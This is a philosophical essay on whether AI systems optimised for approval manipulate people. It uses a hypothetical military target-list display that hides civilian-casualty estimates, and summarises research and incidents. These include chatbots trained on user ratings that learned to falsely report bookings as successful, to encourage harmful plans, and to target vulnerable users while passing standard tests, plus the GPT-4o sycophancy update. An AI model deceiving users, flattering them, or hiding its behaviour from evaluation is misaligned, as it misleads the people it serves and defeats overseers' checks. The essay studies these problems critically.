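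A warning would not have the same result for the leftover list. If the people maintaining the old template ignored it, they would be reckless too, perhaps disgracefully so, like a landlord who ignores a broken stair. But they weren't trying to get approvals, or to influence the commander's choice at all. So on both Baron's view and Klenk's, carelessness is manipulative only when combined with an aim.

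In the last version, the developers tested the display and fixed what they could. They moved the estimates to the first screen and made the numbers larger, but the commander was tired and overlooked one of the estimates. On Klenk's narrow reading, a sincere attempt to reveal reasons is not manipulation just because it fails.

However, it matters what "fixed what they could" means. Klenk asks whether revealing reasons played a *decisive* role in the choice of means. If the developers kept the new screen although approvals fell from 60 to 35, revealing reasons was decisive. If they had a rule to adopt only improvements that did not reduce approvals, then approvals were still decisive. The test results would look responsible in a report to the ministry, but the developers would still have been indifferent to revealing reasons wherever doing so reduced approvals.

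### Designer, purchaser or system

On Klenk's view, manipulative influences are easier to identify than manipulators. Suppose the procurement office wrote into the contract that commanders should approve at least 80% of the top nominations, and the developers chose the training procedure to meet that figure. The office set the aim, and the training procedure produced the tab as a means to it, without either the office or the developers choosing the tab.

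The developers are the more natural candidates for manipulator, because they adopted the aim when they rewarded approvals and were best placed to test the results. The purchaser could also be a manipulator if it demanded approvals and didn't care how the developers got them. It would have a better defence if the contract had also required evidence that commanders read the estimates, and the developers had faked that evidence.

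The system could be the manipulator only in a weaker sense. We can call an advertisement misleading without supposing that it has intentions, and we can call a display manipulative in the same way. This describes the display's influence but doesn't settle who is to blame if a wrongful strike follows.

In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) focuses on the victim, arguing that someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. Technology can be involved in such an injustice without being an agent, he argues. If Othello came to suspect Desdemona because of a bad dream, his behaviour would be tragic but not manipulated. If Iago turned out to be a cyborg, Othello would have the same complaint about how he came to his belief.

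This would let the commander say she was manipulated without first finding a manipulator, but it makes the leftover list harder to exclude. If the armed force owed her a display with the civilian estimates in plain view, an injustice may explain her decision there too. That depends on what the force owed her and whether an honest oversight can be an injustice.

### When a lack of concern is only an absence

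One might object that indifference is a fault only in something that owes care. We can fault a friend, but not a thermometer, for not caring whether we understand our situation. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the manipulator as violating a norm of care between people. Software isn't a party to that norm, so its lack of concern isn't a fault.

The objection seems right about the software itself. We don't call a stone blind, because blindness is the lack of sight where one would expect it. Similarly, the training procedure isn't callous towards commanders, because no one would expect it to care about them. Klenk could drop the norm and use "indifferent" only to describe how the display came about, but he would then need another explanation of why anyone should object to the display.

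People built the display for a purpose and for a particular user. A commander relies on it to show her what bears on a strike, so the people who supply it owe her some care about whether it does. Engineers likewise owe care to the people who cross their bridge, even though the bridge itself is incapable of care. When developers let a procedure that takes no account of reasons choose what to display, that flaw results from their own failure to take the care they owed her.

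This reply makes the view depend on people again, although not on their intentions. It also makes an optimiser with no responsible people behind it a doubtful case. If the learned list had formed on an abandoned server, its influence might still have the function of winning approvals, but it is hard to say whose indifference it would express.

### The passenger who doesn't look

Designers might also argue in their defence that some influence is unavoidable. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, report that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges, consider opposition to nudging a non-starter for this reason.

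The crowded-subway case is a good answer to the engineer behind the tuned list, because unavoidable bumping doesn't excuse shoving a rival candidate off the train. But the developers of the learned list didn't push anyone deliberately. They are more like a passenger who keeps turning round without looking, wearing a large rucksack he could take off. The crowd excuses only the bumps that would happen even if he took reasonable care.

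In *Blameworthy bumping*, Miyata-Sturm (2019) uses "bumping" to mean unintentional influence that doesn't work through reasons. A doctor might unintentionally frame one treatment more attractively than another, or leave leaflets about it where patients are most likely to notice them. Miyata-Sturm argues that doctors can be blameworthy for bumps that systematically push patients towards harm.

Incentives can make bumps systematic. Miyata-Sturm cites a study in which physicians who lost income made up 10% of the loss by performing more caesarean sections, which paid better than vaginal deliveries. The study couldn't show whether they influenced patients deliberately. Miyata-Sturm thinks some of the influence was probably unintentional, because a motive that tempts some doctors to steer patients knowingly is likely to bias what others say without their noticing. He accepts that this needs more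 research.

The learned list has this kind of incentive built in. Suppose someone pays the passenger for every job candidate who misses an interview. He never decides to push anyone, but over the months he drifts towards the spot by the door where his rucksack knocks the most candidates onto the platform. The crowding explains why he bumps into people, but not why so many of them are candidates who end up off the train.

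A designer who doesn't deliberately push users, but also doesn't check how the design affects them, is therefore at fault if checking was easy and the possible harm was serious. Both are true for a target list. Watching a few commanders use the screen for an hour would probably have revealed the problem with the tab. This criticism applies to whoever kept the old template as well as to the developers of the learned list. But only the developers had set up a process that pushed towards approvals, so on Klenk's view only their failure to check might count as manipulation.

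## Influence selected by an optimisation process

Only people can be careless, so a theory that relies on carelessness has trouble with a display for which no person is responsible. Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson (2022), in *Manipulative Machines*, look instead at why the display exists. Under their *selection condition*, a feature manipulates someone only if it exists partly because it tends to influence people in that way. The tab in the tuned list meets this condition because the engineer put it there for its effect on commanders, and the tab in the learned list meets it because the same effect kept it there during training. Klenk's functional reading of aims gives the same result for both lists, but the selection condition does not refer to indifference.

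The condition covers people, animals, institutions and machines. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) quotes it as requiring that the feature's presence be "partly explained by its tendency to have that influence" on the person affected or on others relevantly like them. Because the explanation need only be partial, the tab can meet the condition even if it also saves space. The inclusion of relevantly similar people matters because the commander may never have used the system while it was being trained. If the developers trained it on staff officers who leave tabs closed, and she leaves them closed too, the officers' habit helps to explain what she sees.

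### Why the condition is only half of an account

The condition excludes the streak of mud, which would have landed in the same place whatever the woman believed about cracks. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a blog post that summarises the paper, gives a similar example. Daniel has been sober for three months and has recently left a relationship that revolved around drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner, and he suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger's face has changed his desires without giving him a reason, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him, because Daniel's reaction played no part in making the face look as it does.

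The post contrasts this with an imaginary Instagram algorithm. An engineer wants it to suggest videos and advertisements that interest people, and measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After training, the algorithm shows American users far-right videos that call for insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise and others are repelled but can't look away, and both groups keep watching and clicking. The engineer did not foresee this. But the algorithm shows the videos partly because they keep people watching for longer than they would rationally have chosen to, so it meets the condition.

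An influence can meet the condition without being manipulative, because many harmless things exist for their effect on people. Road engineers keep a warning sign if it makes drivers slow down before a bend, and teachers keep an explanation if pupils understand it. The condition therefore has to be combined with an account of what the influence does to a person. The blog post uses the bypassing-reason account. Barnhill's definition would also work, especially with the clause about self-interest repaired, because the condition supplies the requirement on the source that it lacked. On either account, the learned list manipulates the commander and the leftover list doesn't.

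The influence that explains why training kept the feature must also be the faulty one. If training kept the tab only because it came with a clearer map that commanders liked, then hiding the civilian estimates was not part of the reason the tab was kept.

### Sixty approvals and seventy-five

An *optimisation process* is a procedure, such as machine training or repeated interface testing, that keeps whatever scores best on a chosen measure. Suppose the process compares two layouts for a target list, using the same 100 nominations and similar groups of reviewers. When the estimate of civilian presence is on the first screen, reviewers approve 60 nominations, the same 60 they would approve with full information. When the estimate is behind a tab, they approve 75, but they would reverse 15 of those if they saw the estimates.

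The process scores each layout by the share of nominations that reviewers approve. Let N be the number of nominations, and let aᵢ(d) equal 1 if reviewers approve nomination i under layout d, and 0 if they don't. The objective is

J(d) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ(d).

The first-screen layout scores 0.60 and the tab scores 0.75, so the process keeps the tab. To see where the difference comes from, let fᵢ equal 1 if reviewers would approve nomination i on full information, and 0 otherwise. The score then splits into approvals they would stand by and approvals they would reverse:

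J(d) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ(d) fᵢ + (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ(d)(1 − fᵢ).

This is 0.60 + 0 for the first-screen layout and 0.60 + 0.15 for the tab. Without the mistaken approvals, the two layouts would tie. The tab won because it leads reviewers to approve nominations they would otherwise reject, which is the kind of explanation the selection condition requires.

The same scores could have an innocent cause. Suppose reviewers would approve 75 nominations on full information, but a cluttered first screen makes them overlook 15 good ones. A tidier layout would raise the score from 0.60 to 0.75 by improving their judgement. Developers who looked only at approvals couldn't distinguish this case from the original one.

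The condition is harder to apply when only some of the extra approvals are mistakes. Suppose that reviewers would stand by ten of the 15 extra approvals and reverse five. Without the five mistakes, the layout would have scored 0.70 and still won. The condition concerns why a feature is there, not how well it scored, so on a strict reading this layout does not meet it. But a process that compares hundreds of layouts might well include a rival that produced the ten good approvals without the five mistakes. If so, the mistakes decided which of the two survived, and the layout meets the condition.

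### A score that reviewers can't affect

Now suppose the process scores the system's identifications. Let mᵢ be what the system says nomination i is, such as a weapons store, and let tᵢ be what an independent team later establishes. The new objective is

K(d) = (1/N) Σᵢ [mᵢ = tᵢ],

where the bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The layout d appears on the left but not on the right. If the system identifies 80 of the 100 nominations correctly, it scores 0.80 under either layout, so swaying reviewers earns no reward.

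| Layout | Approvals reviewers would stand by | Approvals they would reverse | Score on approvals | Score on verified identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate on the first screen | 60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Estimate behind a tab | 60 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

This depends on what the team checks. An armed force might naturally verify only the nominations that reviewers approved, and reward the system for each correct one. If 80% of the identifications are right among the approved nominations too, the first-screen layout scores 48 points and the tab scores 60. The system is again rewarded for swaying reviewers, although every point is for a verified identification. To prevent this, the team has to check all the nominations, or a random sample of them, without relying on the display or the reviewers' decisions.

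A score that doesn't reward misleading reviewers doesn't reward informing them either. Nothing in K keeps the civilian estimates on the first screen, so the developers would have to put them there and stop the optimisation process from moving them. Correctly identifying a target also isn't enough to justify a strike, because a weapons store can have thirty people living next door.

Developers who want to keep counting approvals could instead show reviewers the full information afterwards and subtract a penalty for each approval they reverse. With a penalty of λ, the first-screen layout scores 0.60 and the tab scores 0.75 − 0.15λ, so the first-screen layout scores higher if λ is greater than 1. Klenk, in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, argues that intending to maximise a behaviour necessarily crowds out the intention to reveal reasons for it. This fairly describes an objective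 that counts only approvals, but a large enough penalty makes the process favour the layout that shows reviewers their reasons. Someone has to measure the reversals, however, which takes more work than counting clicks.

### Defaults that stay

Two defaults can look identical even though only one meets the condition. If the list opens with its tabs closed because an old template did, and nobody has ever compared the alternatives, the default fails the condition. If a testing tool tried opening the tabs automatically, recorded fewer approvals and switched back, the default meets the condition, even if nobody read the results.

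A default can also start as a leftover and later be selected for its effect. The closed tabs, for example, might survive a test ten years later because they win more approvals. From then on, that effect helps explain why they are still there. Investigators who asked only who designed the template would miss this.

The hardest defaults to classify are those that survive because the people they influence never complain. Suppose a support team changes a default only when users object to it. Commanders who leave the tabs closed don't know what they have missed, so they don't object, and the tabs stay closed. The default can survive because nobody notices its influence, rather than because of the influence itself, since a default that influenced nobody wouldn't draw complaints either.

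That changes if the commanders who resist the influence are the ones who complain. Suppose the team changes any default that draws more than 30 complaints from 100 commanders. With the tabs closed, 80 commanders never open them or complain. The other 20 open every tab, and 15 of them complain about the extra clicks, so the team keeps the default. If closed tabs didn't discourage anyone from reading the estimates, all 100 commanders would open them, 75 would complain at the same rate, and the team would change the default. In this version, the tabs stay closed because they keep most commanders from reading the estimates. The default therefore meets the condition, although nobody chose a measure or compared two layouts.

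To classify such a default, investigators have to estimate what would have happened if it hadn't swayed anyone. They can't estimate this from the complaints file alone, because it contains 15 complaints about clicking and none about missing information.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation by machines along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They don't propose a definition, and they point out problems with including or excluding most of these axes in one.

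A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues make this more precise with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. A system has an "instrumental control incentive" over something if a path runs from the system's action, through that thing, to its reward. A path runs from the layout through the reviewer's decision to the reward when the system is rewarded for approvals, but no path runs through the reviewer when it is rewarded for verified identity.

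An incentive isn't sufficient for manipulation, because a system may have too little data or training to act on it. Carroll and colleagues think it isn't necessary either, since a system with random settings could, by a very unlikely coincidence, behave exactly like a manipulator. The selection condition excludes this case, so a random display that misled people by chance would be no more manipulative than the mud.

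On their behavioural definition, a system intends a behaviour if it "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how the behaviour affects some objective. They use this definition to distinguish a systematic pattern from an accident, and stress that it involves no claim about the system's mind and doesn't excuse its designers.

It is hard to say whether the learned list has intent in this sense. One test that Carroll and colleagues discuss, from Kenton and co-authors, is whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. The training process passes this test because, if reviewers started opening every tab, it would drop the tab once another layout won more approvals. A list installed after training has finished fails, since it would keep the tab where it is. Even the training process may not have planned anything, since trial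 and error can find a successful layout without representing why it works. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how to measure intent.

They also consider leaving intent out and counting any behaviour that is covert, harmful and incentivised as manipulation. They worry that a system trying things at random might do something manipulative once, by accident. The selection condition deals with this. When the process first tries the tab, it hasn't yet selected it for its effect on reviewers, so the tab doesn't manipulate them. Once the process has kept the tab for the approvals it brings, the tab does manipulate them. It is odd that two reviewers could see the same screen a week apart and only the later one would be manipulated, but biological adaptation works the same way. A random mutation that makes one orchid look like a bee isn't an adaptation until it has helped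 orchids to reproduce.

Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. They suspect that manipulation requires it, because someone who knows about an influence and accepts it is being persuaded, while someone who knows about it and doesn't accept it is being coerced. But a parent who gives in to nagging is aware of it and doesn't welcome it, and still isn't being coerced, because they could have refused.

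Judging harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. This is difficult for a social media feed because the alternative might be posts in chronological order, a competitor's feed or no social media at all, and each would change people's opinions differently. It is easier for the target list, where the natural comparison is with the decisions reviewers would make if they had full information. They would reverse 15 approvals, a number that measures the damage to their judgement but not how many people might die as a result.

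### What happens when systems learn from approval

The worked example matters because training can produce influence that developers didn't plan. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, at a time when companies were starting to train chatbots on users' ratings. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, to produce the kinds of answers that earned a thumbs-up from users played by other language models.

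In one setting, a user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often told users that the booking had succeeded, or raised doubts about whether they should travel. In another setting, users wanted support for harmful plans, including drug use and violence, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. Before training, it almost always behaved acceptably in both settings. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, which is good evidence that it developed because of its effect on ratings.

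When only 2% of the users in the therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise and influence them while behaving well with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between it and the original model. A system that generates target lists could similarly pass an inspection if it learned to hide estimates only from the commanders who never look for them.

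To try to fix the problem, Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to steer users away from booking instead. Training favoured whatever earned good ratings, so preventing one behaviour that earned them still allowed the chatbot to learn others.

The experiment had no real users, and Williams and colleagues describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. In that setting, a harmful choice reliably gives the user a good experience. They found similar behaviour in the Gemma-2 models, but even the largest, with 27 billion parameters, is small by current standards. They cite a study by Wen and co-authors in which models trained on people's judgements came to mislead the people judging them, though the stakes were lower.

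The chatbot's written reasoning also shows how difficult it is to establish intent. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason before answering, it nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. Some readers might conclude that the model meant to help the user. Others might see proof of intent in the reasoning, which quite often showed a willingness to deceive users, supposedly for their own good. Both interpretations assume that the written reasoning reflects how the model arrived at its answer, which earlier research gives reason to doubt.

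### An update that users liked

In a well-documented case with real users, OpenAI released an update in April 2025 to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

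The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the users' response.

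So users' approval could favour the flattery twice, first in training and then in the decision to release the model. This closely resembles the learned list. OpenAI's staff wanted a model that people liked, and they kept one that people liked partly because it flattered them. But the only detailed explanation comes from OpenAI, which says only that user feedback likely amplified the problem.

The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's earlier admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone can rate an answer within seconds and regret following it a month later. A score based on immediate ratings shares J's flaw of counting an approval even if the reviewer would reverse it.

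### Traits that training didn't select

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) complicates this explanation. It measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of models whose developers had released the intermediate versions. Developers usually train a model to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and then to favour answers that people or other models prefer. Many researchers had blamed this last stage, called preference training, for sycophancy.

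Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, when the models scored at least 92% as high on three tests of sycophancy as they did afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In a test of how readily models flatter users who ask for personal advice, SmolLM3's score rose from 41.2% to 76.6% when it was trained to imitate good answers, then fell to 74.2% after preference training.

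If a chatbot learned to flatter people by imitating flattering answers, its flattery didn't have to win anyone's approval during training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how a model can also pick up a tendency to agree with users from the "teacher" models used in its preference training, even when the training data look harmless. In both cases, the chatbot might influence people in a way that nobody planned and that its own training didn't select for its effect on them.

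These results don't contradict OpenAI's account, because Yang and colleagues studied models with at most 8 billion parameters and their preference training didn't use live ratings from the public. The results also don't show whether preference training maintained the flattery. Natural selection can preserve a trait without making it more common, by removing individuals that lose it. Preference training might similarly have kept flattery from declining. Researchers could test this by comparing preference training with training that penalises flattery and training that ignores it.

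A result from OLMo 3 is relevant to the proposal to score verified identity. On a test of agreement with users' stated opinions, the model scored 81.8% after preference training and 93.5% after a later stage that rewarded verifiable answers. The comparison doesn't establish why the score rose, but it suggests that influence on users can increase even in a stage whose reward doesn't obviously depend on pleasing them. Developers who stop rewarding a model for swaying people therefore still have to test for other causes of influence.

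Imitation also raises the question of how far back the explanation can go. Suppose a contractor copies the learned list's layout for another army because it looks modern. The tab is in the copy partly because it won approvals in the original, as without those approvals there would have been no tab to copy. The copy therefore seems to meet the selection condition. Otherwise, a company could stop a manipulative design from counting as manipulative by copying it.

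But if any earlier selection counts, the condition may exclude too little. People flatter each other because flattery often works, so a chatbot that imitates them has inherited a habit that exists partly because of its effect. Much of what people say has a similar history. A sensible limit might be to count earlier selection only if it produced the specific feature, such as this arrangement of tabs, and not a general human habit. That limit is vague, and chatbots that learned flattery from other chatbots are a borderline case.

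### Selection without a manipulator

A reader could accept all of this and still deny that anything manipulated the commander. A false rumour that someone has poisoned a town's water raises a similar doubt. Frightened people repeat it, the less alarming versions die out, and everyone who passes it on is sincere. The rumour has its most frightening details partly because they frighten people into repeating it, and it leaves them with a false belief. It is therefore a candidate for manipulation under the trickery account combined with the selection condition. Many people would say that calling it manipulation is just a figure of speech, and that selection explains the panic without making the rumour a manipulator.

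Some verbs apply literally to things without aims, as when a thermostat regulates the temperature of a room, while others, such as "lie", require a mind. The dispute is about which kind of verb "manipulate" is, so pointing out that the rumour has no intentions doesn't settle it.

A stronger objection is that it is unclear what the manipulator would be. The commander's list is finished and no longer changes in response to anyone, while the training process that was adjusted in response to reviewers may have ended months ago. Pepp and co-authors' wording suggests that the manipulator is whatever has the feature, which would be the list. Cardiff University similarly identifies the algorithm as the manipulator in the Instagram case, but places the duty to take precautions on the companies that release such algorithms. This is coherent as long as "manipulator" means only the source of the influence.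 That is a weaker meaning than usual, and to that extent the objection is right.

Graff has a more practical objection. He agrees that the selection condition sorts examples correctly, but points out that usually nobody can explain why a complex learning algorithm produced a particular output. He doesn't want companies to escape criticism just because of this. On his "autonomy risk view", influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably risks undermining people's autonomy and the influencer could have refrained from it. He compares this to exposing people to asbestos, which is wrong whether or not a particular person falls ill. He leaves open whether to call such influence manipulation.

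The selection condition requires less explanation than Graff suggests. Farmers knew that breeding had made their sheep woollier long before anyone understood genes. Developers can likewise compare approvals under different layouts, or retrain the system without rewarding approvals and see whether the tab reappears. Neither test requires them to trace the calculations inside the network. But these tests take records and access that an outsider may not have. Graff's view would be more useful to a regulator who has to decide whether to allow a system before anyone uses it.

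His view would, however, treat the learned and leftover lists alike if their developers could have predicted the same risk, which would obscure a difference that matters to whoever has to repair them. An armed force can fix the leftover list by moving the civilian estimates out of their tab. If it does the same to the learned list but keeps training the system to win approvals, the system may come to show the estimates in small grey type, or crowd the first screen so much that nobody reads to the bottom. The chatbot adapted in this way when it stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of travelling, though no one had intended either behaviour.

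## Whether the missing manipulator matters

The views discussed so far mostly agree that the tuned list manipulates the commander, but they disagree about the other two histories. The table gives the usual version of each view.

| View | Tuned list | Learned list | Leftover list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trickery | Yes, if the engineer hid something he thought relevant | No, because nobody tried to lead her astray | No, because nobody tried to lead her astray |
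| Vulnerability | Yes, because he counted on her leaving tabs closed | Yes, if a process without a mind can exploit a habit | No, because her habit doesn't explain the tab |
| Bypassing reason | Yes, because the tab kept a relevant fact out of her reasoning | Yes, because the effect is the same | Yes, because the effect is the same |
| Indifference | Yes, because he wanted approvals and didn't choose the tab to show her reasons | Yes, because training served approvals, whatever she understood | No, because the tab had no function of influencing her |
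| Selection condition, plus a faulty effect | Yes, because he put the tab there for its effect | Yes, because training kept the tab for its effect | No, because the effect doesn't explain the tab |

Some versions of these views give different verdicts. Barnhill's definition requires no aim, so it would change both of the trickery account's negative verdicts. Gorin and Renzo require something deliberate, so they do not count the learned and leftover lists as manipulation. Four of the five views count the learned list as manipulation, one of them conditionally, but this majority proves little because philosophers built the views around different examples.

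Suppose that a month after the strike, investigators tell the commander everything about the learned list, including why the tab was there, how many approvals it produced and which tests the developers skipped. It isn't clear that she would learn anything more if they also told her whether this was manipulation.

### Looking for another right

Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, asks what makes some manipulation wrong, apart from its bad effects. A common answer is that it makes the victim reason worse. Gibert's alternative, the "Reductive View", is that manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes another of the victim's rights against interference.

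Her case rests on examples of manipulation that seem harmless, several of which Parmer (2024) describes in an unpublished reply, *Manipulation in Work and Play*. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, so that he'll take bad risks. A lawyer picks an expert witness partly because he is a charismatic family man. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters and ties, because the price of a suit will make him willing to pay more for a sweater.

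The saleswoman has made a small tuned list, choosing its order for the effect on someone's decision. His reasoning is worse for it, but Gibert doesn't think she wrongs him. If Gibert is right, an influence can damage someone's reasoning without wronging them, and we can't tell from a definition of manipulation when to object to it.

On this view, investigators should ask which of the commander's rights the display infringed. The people living near the second target have much weightier rights at stake, but Gibert's formula concerns the person whose reasoning someone influences. A right not to be misled is a better candidate than a right to see the civilian estimates, which looks like a right to help rather than a right against interference. Gibert appeals to a right not to be misled in the case of Molly, who wants to date Tom and tells him, truthfully, that her rival Sue has only ever dated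 tall men. Tom is short, and Molly hopes he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him.

The engineer behind the tuned list misled the commander in much the same way, by arranging true information so that she would draw the wrong conclusion. It is less clear that anyone misled her in the other two histories. In an extract on the website Soziopolis, Gibert describes the relevant rights as rights "against other people's interference". So even if investigators gave up the word "manipulation", they would still have to decide whether an unplanned display amounts to interference by the people who supplied it.

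Parmer objects that Gibert needs to explain why so many people are wrong when they complain that someone manipulated them. On Gibert's view, this complaint is never correct as it stands, because it is either about something else or mistaken. Parmer also thinks that the right not to be misled is ad hoc, since it would take a very careful theory of rights to forbid misleading people but allow manipulating them.

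He argues that some of the tactics in these examples are more controversial than Gibert allows, and that the rest belong to competitive activities with their own conventions. Basketball players, for example, put up with taunts as part of a game they value. Manipulation might therefore be wrong by default but permissible where such a convention applies.

This reply matters for the commander because she isn't competing with her software supplier. A basketball player expects opponents to try to manipulate him, and a shopper has some idea what saleswomen do, but the commander reasonably expects the display to serve her interests. Even if Gibert is right about games and shops, these cases are a poor guide to a target list. Gibert's approach is still useful because it directs investigators to what people owed the commander. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes similar advice from Barnhill,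 who suggested in 2022 that applied ethicists should identify the feature that prompts the charge of manipulation and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem.

### Two hundred extra approvals

It may also be a mistake to look for the problem at the scale of one commander and one tab. *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (Benn and Lazar, 2021) discusses using AI to analyse people's data and then target them with attempts to change their behaviour. It distinguishes "interactional" criticism, of what one party does to another, from "structural" criticism, of the institutions and distributions of power that many such interactions produce.

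Benn and Lazar think critics of online influence rely too heavily on the interactional kind. A targeted advertisement usually has only a small chance of changing any one person's mind, and the change may matter little if it happens. But a small chance spread over millions of people can decide an election. They call this "stochastic manipulation".

A target list could have a similar effect. Suppose that closing the tabs raises the chance of approval by two percentage points, and that an armed force reviews 10,000 nominations during a campaign. A commander who reviews twelve of them would approve 0.24 more targets on average, which she could never detect from her own decisions. The whole force would approve about 200 more.

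The 200 approvals differ from votes in an election because each one may lead to a strike that does serious harm by itself, for example to a family living beside the target. A single changed vote hardly ever matters, so the harm in an election lies almost entirely in the total. The structural complaint about the approvals therefore adds to the individual one without replacing it.

It adds a complaint about power. A general who wanted the force to accept more risk to civilians would have to issue an order, which lawyers could read and other officers could challenge. The developers of the learned list changed how much risk the force accepted just by choosing what to reward, and nobody had given them the authority to do that. Benn and Lazar object that technology companies know how well their influence works while everyone else has to guess, but with the learned list, even the developers don't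 know how well its influence works.

Benn and Lazar also think that manipulation wrongs the individual in two ways. It undermines the victim's autonomy, and the manipulator treats her as a subordinate whose will he can direct. They argue that this disrespect is greater when the manipulator is more likely to succeed.

Suppose one person manipulates a single victim with an almost infallible trick, while another tries a feeble trick on 25 people and it works on only one. Benn and Lazar assume that a feeble trick that fails is nearly as wrong as one that works. If the feeble trick that worked were also as wrong as the almost infallible one, each of the 24 people who saw through it would have nearly as serious a complaint as the first person's victim. That is hard to believe, so they conclude that successful manipulation is less wrong when it was unlikely to succeed.

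The argument depends on comparing attempts, and nobody tried to manipulate the commander with the learned list. That list damages her decision as much as the tuned list does, but nobody set themselves above her by deciding to direct her will. If the wrong of manipulation includes both the damage and the act of setting oneself above someone, an unplanned display can involve at most the damage.

### Loose talk

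One compromise is to reserve "manipulation" in the strict sense for people and use a weaker term for machines. The philosopher Sven Nyholm speaks of "manipulation-like" influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups this with a suggestion it credits to Pepp and co-authors, that technologies manipulate in a looser sense.

Loose talk can be useful. When a forecaster says that a storm threatens the coast, people board up their windows, but they don't think the storm can be reasoned with. They know which of the inferences they would draw about a threatening person also apply to a storm.

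Similarly, calling the learned list manipulative, even loosely, could warn the armed force that moving the tab may not be enough if training on approvals continues. It doesn't imply that the training procedure is morally responsible. "Faulty" or "confusing" would not give this warning, and would describe the leftover list just as well.

People are less practised at talking about software than about storms, however. Some will hear "manipulative" and look for someone to blame, perhaps the engineer who last edited the screen. Others will hear "manipulation-like" and conclude that the problem is less serious than real manipulation, although the strike kills the same people. A report that used either term would need to explain which inferences readers should draw from it.

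### What remains if no harm is done

Removing the harm helps show whether being used by someone is a separate wrong. Suppose the hidden estimate for the second nomination was zero, so the commander would have approved the strike even if she had seen it. She could still reasonably be angry with the engineer when she discovered his trick, because he had tried to settle a question that was hers to decide. If the tab came from an old template instead, she might be alarmed at how easily things could have gone wrong, but nobody would have tried to settle the question for her.

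The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example in which manipulation benefits the victim. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, so Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He may well be right to do it, but it would have been better to find another way to help her, which suggests that something is wrong with manipulation even when it helps.

Renzo's explanation, that a manipulator makes another person's ability to choose serve his own purposes, fits both examples. Unlike a template, the engineer could also have told the commander why he thought the second target was worth a strike and let her disagree, but he chose to arrange her screen instead.

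She could still object to what the engineer did even if he retired the next day and the force replaced his software, leaving her safe from him. So her objection need not be just a reaction to the danger that he might trick her again, as a sceptic might claim.

This seems to be the best reason to think the missing manipulator matters. The developers of the learned list wanted approvals, but they would have been just as pleased if she had approved carefully. She can complain that they took too little care over what she saw, but not that they set out to decide for her.

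The difference matters less when many lives are at stake. If a tuned list hid one estimate and a leftover list hid twelve, the force should normally repair the leftover list first. The people near the targets have little reason to care whether someone manipulated the commander, so her complaint against the engineer shouldn't determine the order of repairs.

### Chuck, Sally and the storm

If an engineer wrongs the commander by using her, he might also reduce her responsibility for what she does. To test ideas like this, philosophers of free will imagine a person changed by a manipulator, then replace the manipulator with a natural force that has the same effect and ask whether the person is any more to blame.

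The standard examples are extreme. The philosopher Alfred Mele describes two killers, Chuck and Sally. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he had mixed feelings about torturing animals, so he freely set out to get rid of his scruples, and succeeded. He now kills a homeless man. Sally goes to bed as one of the kindest people on earth. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and implants Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour. The desire surprises her, but she finds that it fits everything she now values, and she kills him that afternoon.

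Many people blame Chuck but not Sally, although their reasoning just before they kill is much the same. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) compares two kinds of explanation. "Bypassing views" excuse Sally because her new values bypassed her capacity to assess them and accept or reject them. "Manipulator-focused views" excuse her because another agent gave her those values.

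These explanations have different implications for Natalie, who is as gentle as Sally until an electromagnetic storm changes her values overnight. On bypassing views, she is excused too. On manipulator-focused views, she generally can't be, because a storm isn't an agent, and supporters of these views often happily accept that result.

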